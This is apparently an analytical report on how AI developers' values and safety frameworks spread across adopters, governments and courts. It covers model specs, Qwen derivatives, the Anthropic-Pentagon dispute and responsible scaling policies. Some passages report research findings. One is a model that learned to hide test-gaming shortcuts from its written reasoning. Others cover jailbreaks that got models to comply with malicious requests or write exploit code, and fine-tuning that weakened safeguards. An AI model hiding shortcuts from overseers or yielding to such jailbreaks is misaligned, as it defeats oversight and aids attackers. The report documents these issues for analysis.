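| How officials check | Assessment and registration before launch, then audits | Mainly documents that the developer supplies |
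| What a violator risks | Fines or closure of the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

The American order is much narrower, and a developer can ignore it by giving up federal customers. But it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of what a neutral model must avoid. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", and Buyl and colleagues warn that governments could abuse rules that demand it. They prefer transparency about how companies design their models, and enough competition that no single model dominates.

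That objection is strong against any claim that a model has no point of view, but weaker against the more modest standard that a model should treat similar requests from opposing sides the same way. Developers can test whether a model meets that standard, and the largest American ones have started to.

### What the specifications ask for

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then the user's. Many of the spec's other rules are defaults that businesses or users can change. The model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, so it shouldn't enforce the law or morality on its own initiative.

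The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains the company's reasons, which Anthropic hopes the model will come to share. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic. It also wants Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct or stop the model, and for now it ranks this above Claude's other ethical judgements.

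The two documents are more alike on politics. Both companies want their models to give balanced information on contested questions and not to push their own views by default. This is close to what the American order calls for, although OpenAI's document already had similar language before Trump signed the order.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political balance in late 2025. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and checked whether both got equally serious help. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94% of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. OpenAI used a different test and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Each company wrote its own definition of bias and used AI models to grade the answers, so the two companies' figures aren't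 comparable. Both tests also concentrated on American politics and wouldn't show how answers about China change when the question is in Chinese.

In a broader test by outside researchers, *SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in developers' published guidelines. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even though it used the developers' own models as judges, which should favour the companies.

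*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for places where model specs give unclear guidance. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to trade one reasonable value against another, such as a company's profits against fairness. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were much more likely to violate the company's Model Spec on the requests where they disagreed most with each other. The AI models that judged compliance agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, so some of these failures come more from the document than from the models.

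Newer models follow their developers' guidelines more closely. In *How well do models follow their constitutions?* (March 2026), Neel Nanda and colleagues used an AI investigator to try to provoke violations of about 200 requirements from Anthropic's constitution. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, violated about 15% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, about 2%. OpenAI's models also got better at following its Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4 came out before the constitution, so it unsurprisingly fits the document less well. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that a developer can now get most of the behaviour it describes, at least in the situations that testers think of.

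Training can still produce behaviour that the maker was trying to prevent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google had partly taught the model to hide its shortcuts, which is one reason the company doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

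## What happens to those values when others build on the model

Many organisations take a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own language, customers or laws. Whether the original developer's values survive depends on what the developer lets these organisations change and what they make the effort to change.

### What the maker still controls

The maker of a hosted model keeps most of the control, since it can change the model or cut off customers at any time. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated.

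Governments can use this control too. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic complied by switching it off for everyone (Vota, 2026, *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor*). Anthropic's other models kept running and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but foreign customers could see that they had little say over which models they could use.

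The maker of an open-weight model can't take it back after release. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the maker can't see what people do with the model on their own computers. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this use was unauthorised but could do little else. Google used to attach a list of prohibited uses to Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but released Gemma 4 in 2026 under a standard software licence without one, probably because the conditions were hard to enforce and put developers off.

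The maker still controls the next version. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best ones. Adopters could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

The best American models are mostly hosted, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open-weight. Lim and Wen (2026), in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, note that the Chinese approach wasn't necessarily a geopolitical plan, though it suits President Xi Jinping's promise to offer AI as an "international public good". CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (March 2026) treats open models as a source of soft power and urges Washington to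 support American ones, partly to counter the influence China hopes to gain. Because the maker of an open model has so little power over its customers, that influence would have to come from the values in the model, or from adopters' goodwill and their need for the next version.

### The most capable and the most adapted

The United States has the most capable models, but developers adapt Chinese ones more often. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was about level with an American model from six months earlier.

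Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. By summer 2026, developers had posted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen there and 82,506 of Google's models, according to a report by the site quoted by Constellation Research. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) takes these figures as a sign that Washington is neglecting a second race, over whose models the world uses.

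Alibaba claims that its models have more than 300,000 derivatives and were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. TNW points out that Hugging Face counted about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, although Alibaba also distributes models through its own site. Both download figures are far higher than Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million, which Fortune (2026) reported in August.

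An earlier count by Hugging Face, from about June, divides the derivatives by type:

| Type | What the developer did | Based on Qwen | Based on Google's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | Trained a small add-on and left the original model unchanged | 94,320 | 38,865 |
| Fine-tuned model | Retrained the model itself | 28,908 | 32,433 |
| Compressed copy | Shrank the model to run on cheaper hardware | 9,564 | 3,187 |
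| Other | | 1,761 | 218 |
| Total | | 134,553 | 74,703 |

Qwen's whole lead comes from adapters and compressed copies, and Google's models have more fine-tuned versions than Qwen's. Adapters take little compute to make, and one developer can post dozens of experiments that nobody else uses. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users but no derivatives on Hugging Face, because it is a hosted model.

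Requests are a better measure, but the available figures cover only part of the market. Fortune (2026) reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter in June were all Chinese. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, so it attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

### Uganda's Sunflower

Sunflower is a language model that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. It understands more than 30 Ugandan languages, most of which the large AI companies neglect, and farmers can use it to get weather forecasts and advice on crops. When the Ugandan government launched it in October 2025, the Ministry of ICT's *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model* described it as a "homegrown" model built "by Ugandans, for Ugandans".

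According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), the developer Ernest Mwebaze first tested Chinese and American models and found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and Sunbird's published tests only partly support the claim about languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen 3 with Google's Gemma 3 before any retraining. Both translated Ugandan languages very badly, and Qwen was slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on another. Cost and ease of adaptation may have mattered more.

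Sunbird retrained Qwen in three steps:

1. It continued Qwen's original training on about 750 million characters of new text. This included out-of-print books, folklore and transcripts of more than 500 hours of radio talk shows. For the larger of two versions, this took about eight hours on eight advanced chips.
2. It trained the model on about 3,000 examples of requests and good answers, most of them translations.
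3. It showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the better one. Some pairs corrected facts, such as the title of the king of Buganda, and others discouraged the model from repeating itself endlessly.

None of these steps was aimed at Qwen's politics. In the first, Sunbird even mixed in sample conversations so that the model would keep following instructions as Alibaba had trained it to. Volunteers tested Sunflower for safety and bias as well as for language, and Sunbird added training examples to fix the problems they reported. Akera and colleagues list limitations such as not understanding slang or replying in the wrong language, but none of them concerns China.

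Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 48,000 times the number of characters that Sunbird added. Waight and colleagues showed with 6,400 Chinese state articles that a small amount of political text can still change a model's politics, but Sunbird's text was mostly about other things.

Some of Qwen's politics seem to have survived in Sunflower. The China Media Project, a research group, asked Sunflower each of its questions three times in Luganda. Some answers, including those on Taiwan's history, were balanced. Others described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of its human rights record and firmly denied that Xi is a dictator. The test was small and didn't include a Luganda model built on something other than Qwen, so it is hard to know how much of the slant came from Qwen.

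One of Sunflower's answers is unlikely to have come from Alibaba. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world, and Qwen's answers readily mention that this is controversial. Sunflower's answer explained the salaries as a reward for hard work and a way to attract talent. The Ugandan government was a partner in the project, but there is no evidence that it asked for this answer. The Ugandan text may be enough to explain it, since Waight and colleagues found that models' answers tend to flatter governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

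Sunbird later also built on Gemma, and sources disagree about why. Munga gives practical reasons. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They fit on a phone and can learn speech, which matters where many people can't read. *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI on allAfrica, instead links the choice to Sunflower's pro-Beijing answers and its evasion of sensitive questions.

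Both reasons may have played a part, but Sunbird's 2026 releases fit Munga's account better. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* is a small model that covers 69 African languages and transcribes speech, while the larger *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* handles only text but translates Luganda better. A developer whose main worry was Chinese propaganda would be unlikely to have built on Qwen again. Nobody seems to have asked the Gemma version the China Media Project's questions, so it isn't clear what values Sunbird got from Google.

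Other African adopters also talk mostly about price. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, told Xinhua that building and maintaining a searchable archive of legal records with a Chinese model cost about $25,000. Simons estimated that using Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses a Chinese model for routine work and Western ones for complex or sensitive tasks. An article in Lawfare argues that no one country's models will win outright because adopters are deliberately hedging. Routine work such as sorting insurance claims also rarely involves political subjects such as Taiwan.

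### Removing a model's politics on purpose

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released an altered version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts had listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity collected 40,000 questions on such topics in several languages and trained R1 to answer them factually. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. In Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the new model rarely dodged a question, and it reasoned about as well as the original. That April, Microsoft released another altered version of R1 and reported that it answered 99.3% of questions on blocked topics.

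Outside researchers found that compressing the model partly undid Perplexity's change. For *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues wrote a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. When they ran it on a smaller version of R1 1776, the censorship was gone, but in a compressed copy of the same model, some refusals that matched the Chinese government's line came back. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. This matters because people with limited hardware often run compressed copies.

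That smaller model began as Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta. To make it reason better, DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Llama picked up R1's political refusals along with the reasoning, so a model from Meta ended up with the Chinese government's values. A developer's values therefore do not always stay with its model when another company trains it further.

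Values can also pass between models without developers noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families. It could therefore matter among Qwen's many derivatives if their developers train them on one another's output, although a preference for owls is very different from a political outlook.

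Political refusals are easier to find and remove from a model than slanted answers, because a developer has to know which questions to check for slant. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that claims to have completely removed censorship from a Chinese model may be exaggerated, because censorship affects every stage of the model's training.

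### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers also try to build in values that have little to do with national politics, such as not helping criminals. In September 2025 NIST published tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse malicious requests. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model doesn't refuse it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

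By July 2026 a model from another Chinese developer, GLM-5.2, had done much better. CAISI, which is part of NIST, sent it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software attacks and were less obviously malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different requests, so the new results can't be compared directly with the 94%.

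Some of the difference between the American and Chinese models also comes from hosting. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their makers run on their own servers, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run for someone who had downloaded them. The comparison is a fair picture of what users get, but it is weak evidence that Chinese developers care less about misuse.

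Adopters can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks, and they can also weaken them without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on a popular set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which customers could retrain only through OpenAI's service, also became less safe. These models are old, and developers have since worked on the problem, but the result suggests that even an adopter who shares the developer's view of safety may have to repeat the safety training and testing.

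### Local versions of American models

A foreign government that wants its own version of a leading American model has to negotiate with its developer. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres and a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. OpenAI has also worked with Estonia's government to bring ChatGPT into secondary schools. OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, but the programme's first data centre partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is not a democracy and imprisons people for criticising its rulers. Semafor reported in early 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati technology company, on a ChatGPT for the UAE that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content.

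Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a localised version of ChatGPT can change defaults such as tone, but it can't override firmer rules, including one against steering users towards an agenda. The Model Spec makes an exception for complying with the law, which could be a large one because the governments most likely to want restrictions can also write the laws. OpenAI could refuse to offer ChatGPT on those terms, but it would lose the government as a customer and possibly as a partner in its data centres.

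Anthropic's constitution lets a business that builds on Claude limit the subjects it discusses. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, whatever the business's instructions, so that they can look elsewhere. A government service could keep Claude from discussing the ruling family, but Claude shouldn't pretend there is nothing to discuss. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids using Claude for censorship on a government's behalf. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic can cut off a customer it finds breaking that rule.

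Governments that dislike these terms can instead build on a model they are free to modify. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose answers they could change without the company's permission.

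## Whose values count when a leading AI company and its government disagree

A developer's terms can displease its own government as well as foreign ones. In early 2026 the American military wanted to use Claude without two of Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic refused to lift them, and the government set out to remove Claude from military systems. Both sides wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they disagreed about what American values required and who had the right to decide.

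### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work. But it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

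On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. According to Defense One (2026), it required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. This language would let the military use a model for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's own policy prohibits. The strategy's section on the meaning of "responsible AI" described a shift from "Utopian Idealism" to "Hard-Nosed Realism".

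Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. If it refused, the department would cancel its $200 million contract and either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to change the model, according to The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails*. Amodei refused on the 26th. He called the last two threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

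Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, even where it is legal. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement was that current models aren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. The second restriction was therefore closer to a manufacturer's safety warning than to a moral rule, and Anthropic could drop it as models improve.

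Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (DW). Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. If both were right, the restrictions made no difference to what the military was doing, and the argument was about who could impose them.

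### The supply chain label

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to an extract from Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched to another supplier. Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied this label to an American company.

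The formal measures were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. He signed the determination on 3 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, then told customers that the label covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, so a company that built aircraft for the Pentagon could still use Claude for its other work. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

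### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had set two of the same limits. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply chain label and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

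The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the same red lines for which it had dropped Anthropic, but in the contract OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law to define the limits. National Review, a conservative magazine, therefore overstated the similarity when it concluded that the Pentagon had accepted the same safeguards.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published contract wording |
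| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | All lawful national security uses except two | All lawful purposes, subject to safety and oversight procedures |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is legal | No intentional surveillance of Americans inside the country, including with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |

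OpenAI and the department added the ban on using purchased data to the contract on 2 March, four days after Amodei published his objection about purchased records. OpenAI said the new wording made explicit what the department already intended. Anthropic's public criticism probably still helped bring about the change, because the addition directly addresses it. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

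The contract protects less on weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each target. OpenAI's clause requires human control only where department policy does. OpenAI relies instead on technical limits. Its models run only on cloud servers, with filters that it maintains and can update, and its security-cleared engineers take part in the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The argument works well for a missile that loses contact with its operators, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take its instructions from a server.

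People outside the department can't check any of this, because the work is classified and OpenAI has published only part of the contract. The published wording is evidence of the norms the two parties profess, but the norms applied in deployment depend on how officials interpret words such as "intentional" and whether OpenAI would end the contract over a violation, as it says it could.

Anthropic never agreed to drop its restriction, but the military had another supplier within a day, so the company's refusal could not by itself set the limits on military AI. Those limits now depend on American law, department policy and the wording OpenAI negotiated.

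### Elected officials or vendors

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*). Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's management. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work when needed. If each vendor had its own list of forbidden uses, the military's options might depend on which model it had bought.

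Amodei agreed that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. He also accepted that the department could choose a contractor whose views were closer to its own.

Amodei's reply is a good argument against the penalties. A government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did, and the principle that elected officials should decide doesn't explain why the government also had to label the seller a security risk. The reply is a weaker defense of the restrictions. Somebody has to decide whether a particular search of phone records counts as mass surveillance, and if the seller decides, it comes close to reviewing the government's operations after all.

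Elected officials also disagreed among themselves. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" that most Americans support (Coons (2026), in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*). Breaking Defense reported that senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to settle. Congress could have resolved the question by forbidding or expressly allowing the two uses, but it had done neither, so "any lawful use" in practice left the choice to the department whenever the law did not address a use.

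### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

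On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the case under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work.

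Katsas's reasoning raises a problem for hosted models, because the court accepted that the maker's continuing control over its model was a security risk. OpenAI also has that control, since its agreement leaves it "full discretion" over its filters. The Pentagon evidently trusted OpenAI more or objected less to its terms. A foreign ministry that buys an American model has more reason to worry about this control, because it has far less influence over the maker than the Pentagon does.

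Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

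### The June withdrawal

In June, while the lawsuits continued, the Commerce Department intervened because it decided that Anthropic had not restricted its newest models enough, whereas Hegseth thought that the company restricted Claude too much.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

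The order that took Fable 5 offline reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It came under export control law, which is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and covered even those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

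Anthropic complied but argued that the order was a mistake. In its tests, older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* warns that if recalling a model over such a narrow flaw became the general standard, it would halt nearly every new release in the industry. These are the company's own tests and arguments, but the government has given little public evidence for its side. Anthropic says that even the letter ordering the suspension gave no specifics.

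The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports on new ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

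This dispute was mostly about procedure, unlike the one over military use. Earlier in June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for a government power to block or reverse their release (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). Anthropic wanted Congress to create that power, with clear rules and technical evidence, but the government used an existing power without either.

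### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI took a more cautious approach with its next model. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

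Officially, no American company needs permission to release a model. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models and expressly ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a *de facto* licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

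Conner had made the fuller case over the summer in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. After the order against Anthropic, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a "voluntary" request. He worries that an administration could use this power to favour companies it likes, or to secretly demand political changes to a model. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the president. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, had also described the June order as the start of an involuntary approval system.

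"Licensing" describes fairly well how the companies behaved that summer, although two cases in one month are a small sample. In some ways the arrangement is harder on developers than a formal licence would be, because a licensing agency normally publishes its criteria and rejected companies can appeal. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS).

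The episode also worked against the government's policy of promoting American AI abroad. RANE, a risk analysis company, warned that such moves could help Chinese developers sell competing models.

### Federal policy since 2023

The United States led in AI throughout these years, but federal officials kept changing what they wanted from developers.

| Date | Federal action | What officials wanted |
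| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Reports on the safety tests of the most powerful models |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Fewer rules and American "dominance" in AI |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan and orders on exports and "woke AI" | Politically neutral models and more sales abroad |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | A "minimally burdensome" national policy |
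| January 2026 | New military AI strategy | Permission for any lawful use |
| June 2026 | Order on advanced models, then export controls | Government access before release, and a say in who gets the model |

The change of president explains only some of this. The same administration issued the December 2025 order and the June 2026 export controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Pentagon policy also changed between Republican administrations. The Pentagon first adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term, but Hegseth's strategy later dismissed much of that kind of thinking as idealism.

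Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, and Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic remove safeguards.

These changes matter less to countries that endorsed a fixed text. More than fifty governments have endorsed the American-led 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, and its commitments have not changed. But a government that had promised to follow whatever Washington considers responsible AI would now be following Hegseth's definition.

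Companies' positions are not much more stable than the government's. OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. American firms and their government disagreed, as they had in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, but this time the firms also disagreed with one another about what to accept.

Some American policies did last. Both administrations limited sales of advanced chips to China. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration last revised in January 2023, remained in force under Hegseth, and OpenAI wrote it into its contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to current surveillance and weapons laws, so the limits will remain even if the government later relaxes those laws. But in the published wording, only the weapons directive is cited by date. The date would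 help keep the directive's current limits in place if the Pentagon weakened it during the contract, but the Pentagon can ask for different terms when the contract ends.

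## How AI safety frameworks spread between companies, laws and countries

While the US government kept changing what it wanted from AI developers, the developers were adopting safety frameworks from one another. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require such documents. This is probably the best example in AI to support the claim that a leading firm's practice becomes everyone's norm.

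### An idea from outside the companies

The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and now calls itself METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a good policy should contain:

1. Limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to go on building more capable models.
2. Protections: which safeguards the developer needs at its current level.
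3. Evaluation: how it will catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
4. Response: whether it is prepared to pause if its safeguards fall behind.
5. Accountability: how outsiders can tell whether it is keeping its word.

Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model. If it couldn't block the help, it should not release the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it should build no more models with such abilities until its security had improved.

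METR hoped this would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if the tests found something. It also wanted companies to try out practices that regulators could later adopt.

Anthropic's policy came out a week before METR's post, but *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic crediting ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with the framework that "inspired our approach". So the practice began with a group that did not sell AI models. Anthropic was not the leader in September 2023 either, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model. METR's role fits Finnemore and Sikkink's concept of norm entrepreneurs better than any theory of leadership. Anthropic showed that a serious competitor would adopt the practice.

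### What OpenAI and Google took

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced that a policy was coming and listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks, a phrase that ARC Evals used for a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself. Under the policy, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk from low to critical in four categories. It could deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower.

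The companies' acknowledgements are good evidence of copying. OpenAI's 2023 policy recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and the company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its approach draws on METR's proposal. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) cites Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's policy, METR's work and guidance from the British government.

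Some of the resemblance goes back to July 2023, when the large American developers promised the White House that they would test for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. A joint paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC had also recommended such tests that May. The companies would probably have tested for similar dangers without Anthropic's example. However, the rule that a bad result limits what the company may do next seems to have spread from METR and Anthropic.

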